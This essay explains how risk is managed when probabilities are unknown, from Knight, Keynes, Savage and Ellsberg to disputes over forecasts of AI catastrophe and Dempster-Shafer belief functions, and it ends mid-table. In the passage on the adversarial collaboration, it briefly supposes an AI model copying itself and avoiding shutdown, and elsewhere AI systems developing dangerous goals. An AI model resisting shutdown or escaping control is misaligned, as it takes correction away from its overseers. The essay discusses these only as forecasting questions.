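# Managing hazards whose probabilities are unknown: risk frameworks beyond forecasting, and their use on advanced AI

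## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Risk management means deciding what to do about hazards, which are things that can cause harm, such as an earthquake fault, a river that floods, or an AI model able to help someone build a weapon. Risk is the potential for adverse consequences, including both how large they could be and how uncertain they are. The same river poses a larger risk to a hospital than to a pasture because flooding a hospital could do more harm.

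Most formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of a harm by its cost to get the expected loss, which is the average loss per year if the same year could be repeated many times. Suppose a flood would do $1 million of damage to a factory, and a barrier that would hold back the water costs $30,000 a year to rent. If the chance of a flood in a given year is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10,000, and the barrier costs more than it saves. If the chance is 5 in 100, the expected loss is $50,000, and the barrier is worth renting. The expected loss equals the rent at 3 in 100, so the barrier saves money on average only if the chance of a flood is higher than that.

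The owner's decision therefore depends only on whether the probability is above or below that break-even point. Two engineers who estimate 5% and 20% give the same advice, while two who estimate 0.1% and 10% give opposite advice. Informed people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI also differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### From known odds to unlisted outcomes

Knowledge about a hazard comes in degrees. It is most complete in cases like the roll of a fair die, where a player knows every outcome and the odds of each.

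Sixty years of readings from a river gauge support a fair estimate of how often the river tops its banks by a few centimetres. For a flood higher than any on record, engineers have to extrapolate. They can still say that a higher flood is rarer than a lower one, but they may have less confidence in any figure they give for how likely such a flood is.

With a new drug, doctors may be unable even to rank the possible harms by probability. Before large numbers of patients have taken it, doctors can list the harms it might do, from liver damage to bad interactions with other medicines. But a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and doctors may have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to such rare harms. This is Knightian uncertainty, which the legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, describes as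 knowing which bad outcomes an action might lead to while knowing little or nothing about how probable each one is. He counts the problems raised by AI among its possible cases.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to results or the probabilities of the inputs to that model. For example, the developers of a new class of AI system and their critics may dispute whether further training will make the system easier or harder to control. Until they agree on that, they have no common model in which to use a probability.

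The same AI system also illustrates the lowest level, unlisted outcomes, which nobody has thought of yet. An expected-loss calculation adds up the items on a list, so it gives a missing item a weight of zero. An analyst can add a line for "something else" and guess its probability, but still won't know how bad the outcome would be or what precaution would help against it. Writers on deep uncertainty often treat unlisted outcomes as its most extreme form.

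A single hazard can involve risk, uncertainty and ignorance at once. For example, there may be good statistics on a drug's common side effects but not on its rare ones, and perhaps no one has considered whether it could affect the patients' grandchildren.

### Knight and Keynes in 1921

Knightian uncertainty is named after an American economist who was trying to explain profit. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) distinguishes three ways of arriving at a probability. With a perfect die, a player can calculate the odds from first principles and has no need to check them by throwing it. An insurer cannot calculate the odds of a house fire this way, so he counts how many buildings burned in the past. When a situation is too unlike any others for counting to work, people rely on what Knight called estimates, as a manufacturer does when deciding whether to enlarge his factory.

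The distinction mattered to Knight because a business can handle measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty differently. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of his bottles will burst, so he treats the breakage as a fixed cost and passes it on to his customers. Insurance likewise turns fires into a fixed cost by pooling many buildings. The manufacturer has no pool of similar decisions, so he has to bear the uncertainty himself, and Knight traced profit to bearing it. Knight reserved the word "risk" for the measurable kind and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, although "risk" in its ordinary sense covers both.

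Knight drew the line between risk and uncertainty less sharply than later accounts suggest. He thought that statistics and estimates differed only in degree, since nothing is wholly unique and anyone can form a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. One could count how many past factory extensions succeeded, though he doubted that any manufacturer would act on the answer. One could also count how often the same person's judgements had turned out right, and he thought that people did this constantly, if informally. He granted that in a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person expresses his confidence as a fraction and acts on it like any other probability. Almost as an afterthought, he set apart the unlisted outcomes, events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee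 them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the English economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) treated a probability as the degree of belief in a conclusion that a given body of evidence makes rational. He argued that evidence sometimes justifies a definite number, but often justifies only a comparison. Black clouds, for example, make rain more probable than it was before, but not by any particular amount. Sometimes the evidence does not justify even a comparison. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no fact about whether rain is more likely than not, and in deciding whether to take an umbrella we may as well "allow caprice to determine us".

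Keynes concluded that an insurance quotation shows only that the underwriter thinks the probability lies below some figure. He was answering the objection that underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a price on almost anything. On 23 August 1912, Lloyd's was asking 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30% against William Taft and 20% against Theodore Roosevelt. These add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of each was sure of a 10% profit whoever won. The prices moved with demand and had to cover the underwriter, but they did not have to measure probabilities. An upper bound on a probability is still useful, and Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, similarly reads Keynes's non-numerical probabilities as a way of treating people as if they held intervals instead of single numbers.

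Keynes also restricted the phrase "unknown probability" to cases where someone lacks the skill to work out what the evidence supports. He did not apply it to cases where evidence is missing, because on his account further evidence produces a different probability rather than revealing the true one. For example, a train passenger who has not seen the accident statistics would get a new probability of an accident by reading them, and would not be discovering the one his existing evidence supports.

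### Chance and lack of knowledge

A second distinction, separate from the ladder, is between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, such as the next roll of a die whose faces are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Someone who rolls an uninspected die five hundred times will learn which numbers are on it and how often each comes up, and can then make a better guess at the next roll. More rolling will not reduce the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the roll itself.

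Knight discussed a similar case, an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that both colours are present, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. If the first man has to bet, he will treat drawing a red ball as an even chance, while the second will put it at 75%. A determinist can argue that the second man's figure reflects ignorance just as the first man's does, because dice made alike and thrown alike fall alike, and complete knowledge would leave no probability at all. Knight himself believed that some things are really indeterminate. Managing a hazard does not require settling that question. It is more useful to ask whether research could reduce the uncertainty before a decision is due.

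Epistemic uncertainty is not always Knightian. A face-down card drawn from a well-shuffled pack is already fixed, so all the uncertainty about it is epistemic, but the probability that it is the ace of spades is known to be 1 in 52.

### The case that every choice implies a probability

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, and the American statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), took a position in which probabilities are never missing. They inferred a person's probabilities from her choices, so she did not have to find a number by introspection.

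Suppose the factory owner can choose between two tickets. One pays $100 if the river floods this year, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. She may prefer the flood ticket if the urn holds one red ball, and will surely prefer the urn ticket if it holds fifty. At some number in between, she will not mind which ticket she gets. If that number is four, she is treating the flood as a 4% chance, however good or bad the river records are.

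Her choices must also be consistent. Suppose she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the river floods and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She would then be paying $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. Savage set out seven conditions on preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she assigned one definite probability to every event and maximised expected utility, the average of how much she values each outcome, weighted by its probability. The most important condition for what follows is the sure-thing principle: if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that shared payment should not affect which bet she prefers.

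On this view, "unknown probability" describes poor evidence. The owner with sixty years of readings and the owner with none may both estimate a 4% chance of a flood. They differ in how much a single wet spring would change their estimates, and the theory can represent that difference without a separate kind of uncertainty. The view also has a practical argument in its favour. An owner who calls the chance of a flood unknowable and rents no barrier acts just as she would if she put it below 3%, so she might as well state the number and let other people examine it. Even the new drug has a reference class, since regulators have seen many earlier drugs and know something about how often rare harms came to light.

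### Ellsberg's urn

Savage offered his conditions as maxims that a thoughtful person would want to follow, not as a description of how people always behave, so careless mistakes do not count against them. A critic needed a case in which people break the conditions, realize it, and stand by their choice. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, described such a case.

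His urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the player chooses first between bets A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

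Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. No single probability of black, *b*, can explain both choices. Preferring A to B means that red seems likelier than black, so *b* is less than 1/3. Bet C wins unless the ball is black, so its chance of winning is 1 − *b*. Bet D's chance is 2/3, so preferring D to C means that 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, which makes *b* greater than 1/3. The usual pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, because A and B pay the same on yellow, as do C and D, and the two pairs differ only in the size of that shared payment.

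Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The player knows the odds for A and D but not for B and C. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) calls bets like B and C ambiguous and describes the preference for known odds as deliberate and orderly. In Ellsberg's account, people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they do not expect it to happen. When he tried his urn problems on leading theorists, Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's conditions, but others violated them and stood by their choices, including Savage himself. A minority of people chose the ambiguous bets each time, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable. Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards repeatedly found the majority pattern.

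Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, made the best reply. He proposed two packages of bets, each decided by a fair coin toss. In the first, heads gives the player bet A and tails gives bet D; in the second, heads gives B and tails gives C. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C ought to prefer the first package. But whichever colour comes out of the urn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance of $100. Ellsberg answered that the coin had changed the problem. It had indeed removed the ambiguity people objected to, but this does not quite explain why two sensible preferences should lead someone to prefer one of two equivalent packages.

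The dispute is still open. Economists have since built many formal theories that allow Ellsberg's pattern, but none commands the agreement that Savage's once did, and his remains the dominant standard of rational choice in economics. Ellsberg's urn shows only that a single probability leaves out how good the evidence behind it is, and that many careful people want that to count when they choose. The urn is also a mild case, because the player knows all the possible outcomes, has firm bounds on every probability, and faces no disagreement about how the urn works.

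### What the methods are for

People who manage hazards under uncertainty or ignorance must first work out what could go wrong, using scenarios and hazard analysis. They can then express how uncertain they are with ranges of probabilities and other measures that reflect the quality of the evidence. To choose what to do, they can use decision rules that don't require probabilities, the precautionary principle, or strategies designed to cope with many possible futures. Because no list of what could go wrong is ever complete, they also need ways to limit harm. Resilience makes failures less damaging, while capability thresholds and safety cases are used to hold a system back until its developer can show that it is safe enough.

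## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe can guide policy

A government considering a limit on the training or release of powerful AI models could do the same calculation as the factory owner, with the cost of the limit in place of the rent. Many people who work on AI safety offer estimates that could go into this calculation, usually the probability that AI will cause human extinction by a given date. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should leave these estimates out. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on such numbers, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic activity or to companies using the results in their own planning.

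### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that her probability estimate is right. She might point to how often similar things have happened. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a set of past cases that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might shift the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent twenty years studying forecasters, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difficulty is a matter of degree, but they think it is far greater for extinction from AI than for Tetlock's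 hardest cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. In their view, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases may not help much in estimating the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took the trend in death tolls from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and extended it to the whole human race. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data covered about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covered another seven, so a very slight downward bend in the trend would lower the estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more.

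A forecaster with too few past cases might reason from a theory instead, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and use them to estimate how often larger ones should occur. They also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is far shakier than anything in the asteroid model. It also doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

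That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters' estimates vary by orders of magnitude. A strong track record could give even a sceptic reason to trust a forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events. Their argument depends partly on a calculation examined below.

Their last premise is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned companies from publishing the weights of their models, the numbers needed to run a copy, much of the burden would fall on researchers and small firms that rely on open models. The government would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worth having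 even if the risk were negligible, an approach they later developed under the name resilience.

### How far the estimates differ, and why

The best evidence on how widely estimates vary comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute presented in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October 2022, experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts alongside superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading each other.

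The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and their upper quartile was 1%. Their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the graph, so it was at least a hundred times smaller than the AI experts' upper quartile. Few participants changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations, they found little quantitative modelling and a good deal of speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

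A question's wording can make an even larger difference. In a survey of 912 college graduates that titotal quotes, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. Trained forecasters may be less easily swayed than these members of the public, but the result shows that some stated probabilities may have little to do with what people already believed about AI.

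The institute then tried to find out why informed people disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study run in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group were experts whom the study's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended, so neither group was a random sample. Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. At the start, the sceptics' median was 0.001 (1 in 1,000) and the concerned group's was 0.25. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 0.0012 and 0.20.

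Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of the gap either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points. They also noted that the two sides would probably disagree less already if a single question could be expected to settle much of the disagreement.

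The groups differed far more about what would happen later. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the median probabilities were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

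These disagreements reflected different views of the world. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Each starting point works rather like a reference class, and the participants had no agreed way to choose between them, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise. But the study also identified evidence that would matter to both sides. Demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make the sceptics more concerned, and years without any would reassure the concerned group.

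### Testing forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% to an event whose true chance is 1 in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F scored better than G. With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion.

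These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. If F gets more questions with probabilities near 50%, he will score worse than G through bad luck, and this luck outweighs the tiny advantage of his better forecasts. Forecasting tournaments usually avoid the problem by giving everyone the same questions. F and G then tie on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and their scores can differ only on the remaining 1%.

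The sum comes out very differently on this basis (own arithmetic, using the essay's other assumptions). Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. When the true probability *p* is below ε, F's expected lead in log score is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)).

F's average lead over all the questions, including ties, is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the lead is also about ε²/4 per question, so its standard deviation is ε/2. After *N* questions, F's average total lead is *N*ε²/4, with a standard deviation of (ε/2)√*N*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average total lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires about 11/ε², or 110,000, questions. The same method gives about 80,000 questions for the Brier score.

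Organisers could do better still by asking only about events with a true probability below 1%, if they could identify them. About 1,100 such questions would be enough, because G would expect 11 of the events to happen and on average only five or six would. So a long enough track record could reveal a 1% floor, but few forecasters have one. The Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions in total. Ranking forecasters from a small contest can be hard even on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

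Testing forecasters gets harder as the probabilities get smaller. An organiser would need about 30,000 independent questions, each about an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such event (own arithmetic). A forecaster who passed that test on floods and bank failures might still be poor at forecasting extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections is no reason to believe her about aliens. This objection doesn't depend on their calculation, and it is the better reason to doubt that track records can show whose extinction forecasts to trust.

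They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens gets an infinitely bad log score. A forecaster who thinks 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 are equally likely to be the right probability will score best on average by reporting about 5%. That figure need not be an exaggeration, because it is the average of the two possibilities and therefore the correct one to use in an expected-loss sum.

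### Deciding without trusting the numbers

Forecasters have replied that even unreliable numbers are useful because they make reasoning accountable. Two people who call a risk "negligible" may mean different things, and neither can be shown to be wrong later. Numbers can also reveal mistakes immediately. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the American power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. Those two figures imply a chance of extinction of at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her original estimate. If she had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would worry her more, nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

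This is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but consistent numbers can still be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to show the evidence and method behind each forecast, not to stop publishing, and they praise the Persuasion Tournament for showing both.

A second reply is that unreliable forecasts undermine confidence in leaving AI unrestricted as much as confidence in restricting it. If the risk could be 1 in a million or 1 in 10, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about probabilities, which they promise to defend in a later essay.

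They answer the general point by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They therefore examine why forecasts might be too high, for example because people worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting, and set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. So the case for inaction depends more on their political premise than on the weakness of the forecasts. That premise is open to dispute. If most national security analysts put the chance of a nuclear attack next year at 5%, few people would want the government to ignore them, even though the analysts would have almost no past cases to go on. A defender of the premise could answer that preparing for an attack limits citizens' freedom less than banning a technology does, but then how much the policy restricts freedom matters as well as the quality of the forecast.

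Some critics go further and say that every policy implies a probability, as Savage's theory suggests. Suppose a measure would halve the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and a government treats extinction as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth buying if the chance of extinction is above 0.02%. The medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters are both well above that, so the government does not have to decide which group to believe. If the measure costs $1 trillion, the break-even point rises to 2%, which is between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3%, so the decision depends on which group the government believes.

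The example shows that a government can sometimes act without settling on a probability. But when a measure costs enough for the disagreement to matter, the government is in the factory owner's position, and turning down the $1 trillion measure amounts to putting the risk below 2%. That figure is only an upper bound, like the one Keynes drew from an underwriter's quotation, and it holds only if the government is trying to minimise expected loss. The government could instead be following a different decision rule, or relying on quantities such as belief and plausibility, which reflect how much evidence there is. The 2% also depends heavily on the assumed loss of $100 trillion. People who count all the generations that might have lived would put the loss far higher, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with a large enough loss, even a tiny probability would justify almost any policy.

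The assumption that the measure halves the risk is at least as hard to defend. A policymaker needs to know how much difference an action would make, and a forecast of the total risk doesn't show this. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, and a forecast of 3% already includes guesses about how hard they and governments will try.

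A forecast of the risk "if governments restrict AI" doesn't necessarily show whether restrictions would reduce that risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the problem with an election. Voters may throw out a government because the economy is already bad, so a change of party can predict a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, governments might restrict AI only after a frightening accident, so catastrophe could be more likely in futures with restrictions even if the restrictions reduced the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasters can tell prediction from causation in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

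### The record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests of ability or effects on the economy. These events are neither unique nor especially rare, and forecasters can find out within a few years whether they were right. Choosing a meaningful milestone is difficult, however. In 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it was of little use to policymakers, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

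Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress of this kind. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest expected too little improvement on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of publications. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the Persuasion Tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

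| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

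Forecasts continued to miss in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This may exaggerate how much ability had improved, since, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three of them between them.

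In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts could still prove right, but AI had already made most of the progress they predicted for the year, with more than seven months left.

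There are two main explanations for why forecasters have underestimated AI progress. One is that progress on different AI tests tends to come together, so their many errors may reflect a single mistake about the years since 2022, and they may do better in future. The other is that their usual method suits AI badly. Good forecasters typically start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, while the people who expected rapid progress relied on a theory that AI improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts disagree about which explanation is right. AI systems that make forecasts don't yet solve the problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes them as close to the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have underestimated AI progress too.

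The participants in the Persuasion Tournament who forecast AI progress best did not agree about the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, which will allow a better test.

The short-range record could still affect how policymakers read forecasts of catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100, a threshold well short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical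 tasks. If the experts also underestimate how likely rapid progress is, their overall estimates of catastrophe are too low by their own reasoning. But doing well on a programming test is far short of being able to do everything, and nobody has a track record that could show whether the 2% and the 10% are right.

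## Measures of uncertainty other than a single probability

A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may have a lot of evidence or almost none, and the number is the same either way. Researchers have proposed several ways to report how good the evidence is. The simplest is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Ranges of probability

An imprecise probability is a set of probability functions. Each function gives every event a number, and the numbers must be consistent, so a function that gives rain 30% must give no rain 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinion. An event's lower probability is the lowest number any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

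Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Every probability distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. The full set holds more information than these ranges because it also shows that the probabilities of black and yellow always add up to 2/3, the chance of drawing a ball that isn't red. For example, a distribution that gives black 1/2 must give yellow 1/6.

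A range of probabilities can show how much someone knows. A gambler who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses can put the chance of heads at 1/2. He might also say 1/2 for a bent coin he has never seen tossed, because he has no reason to favour either side. Imprecise probabilities let him keep 1/2 for the familiar coin and give a range of 0 to 1 for the bent one.

Ranges also arise when people know the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related. Suppose each of two safeguards on an AI model fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both. If the same attacks defeat both safeguards, 10% will get past, and if no attack defeats both, none will. In general, when two events have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*). A developer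 who has tested the safeguards only separately can justify a range of 0 to 10%, but not the 1% figure, because she hasn't checked whether the failures are independent.

The width of a range is not a reliable measure of how little evidence there is. If one trustworthy witness says that the bent coin favours heads and another says that it favours tails, the gambler has more evidence, but his range may be just as wide. A committee that starts with every possible opinion may never learn anything. Some members will be so sure that the coin favours tails that a thousand heads in a row barely move them, so the range for the next toss stays at 0 to 1. An analyst can leave out the most stubborn members, but then she has to judge which opinions are too stubborn to include.

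### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory measures the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists applications in medicine, defence, finance and risk analysis. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using the theory for AI catastrophes. Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

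His first example is a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. Only one face in six definitely has a star, so her belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two faces definitely don't have one, which leaves four that could, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone asks her for a probability, she might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has a star.

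The formal theory, which Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, set out for engineers, starts with a total weight of 1. An analyst divides this weight among sets of outcomes, where ordinary probability would divide it among single outcomes. If *m*(*B*) is the weight on a set *B*, then for any claim *A*

belief(*A*) = the sum of *m*(*B*) over every set *B* that lies wholly inside *A*,

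plausibility(*A*) = the sum of *m*(*B*) over every set *B* that overlaps *A*.

The plausibility of a claim is therefore one minus the belief that it is false. For the die, the weights are 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on the set "star or blank". The 3/6 counts towards the plausibility of a star but not towards the belief in one. If the player turned over the hidden faces, each face's 1/6 would move to either "star" or "blank", and belief and plausibility would equal the same ordinary probability.

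The theory works most naturally with indirect evidence. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is reliable, Mustard did it. If she isn't, her accusation is no evidence either way. The jury's belief in his guilt is therefore 0.8, but its belief in his innocence is 0, not 0.2. To give a probability of guilt, the jury would also need to know how likely Mustard was to be guilty apart from her testimony.

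Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, points out that the theory achieves this by not using what the witness said to reassess her reliability. A Bayesian, who updates probabilities on all the evidence, has to consider every part of her statement, even where nobody has supplied a probability. If unreliable witnesses tend to accuse people they dislike, and Mustard is this witness's old enemy, a Bayesian would trust her less after hearing her accuse him. In the Dempster-Shafer calculation, her reliability stays at 80% unless someone enters the grudge as separate evidence.

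### From probabilities to triplets

For AI, Lohn asks experts to divide their judgement into a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1. C is their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is their certainty that there won't be one, and I is their ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and the plausibility of catastrophe is C + I. The die's triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

He converts a triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N. Two very different triplets can then give the same answer:

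| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
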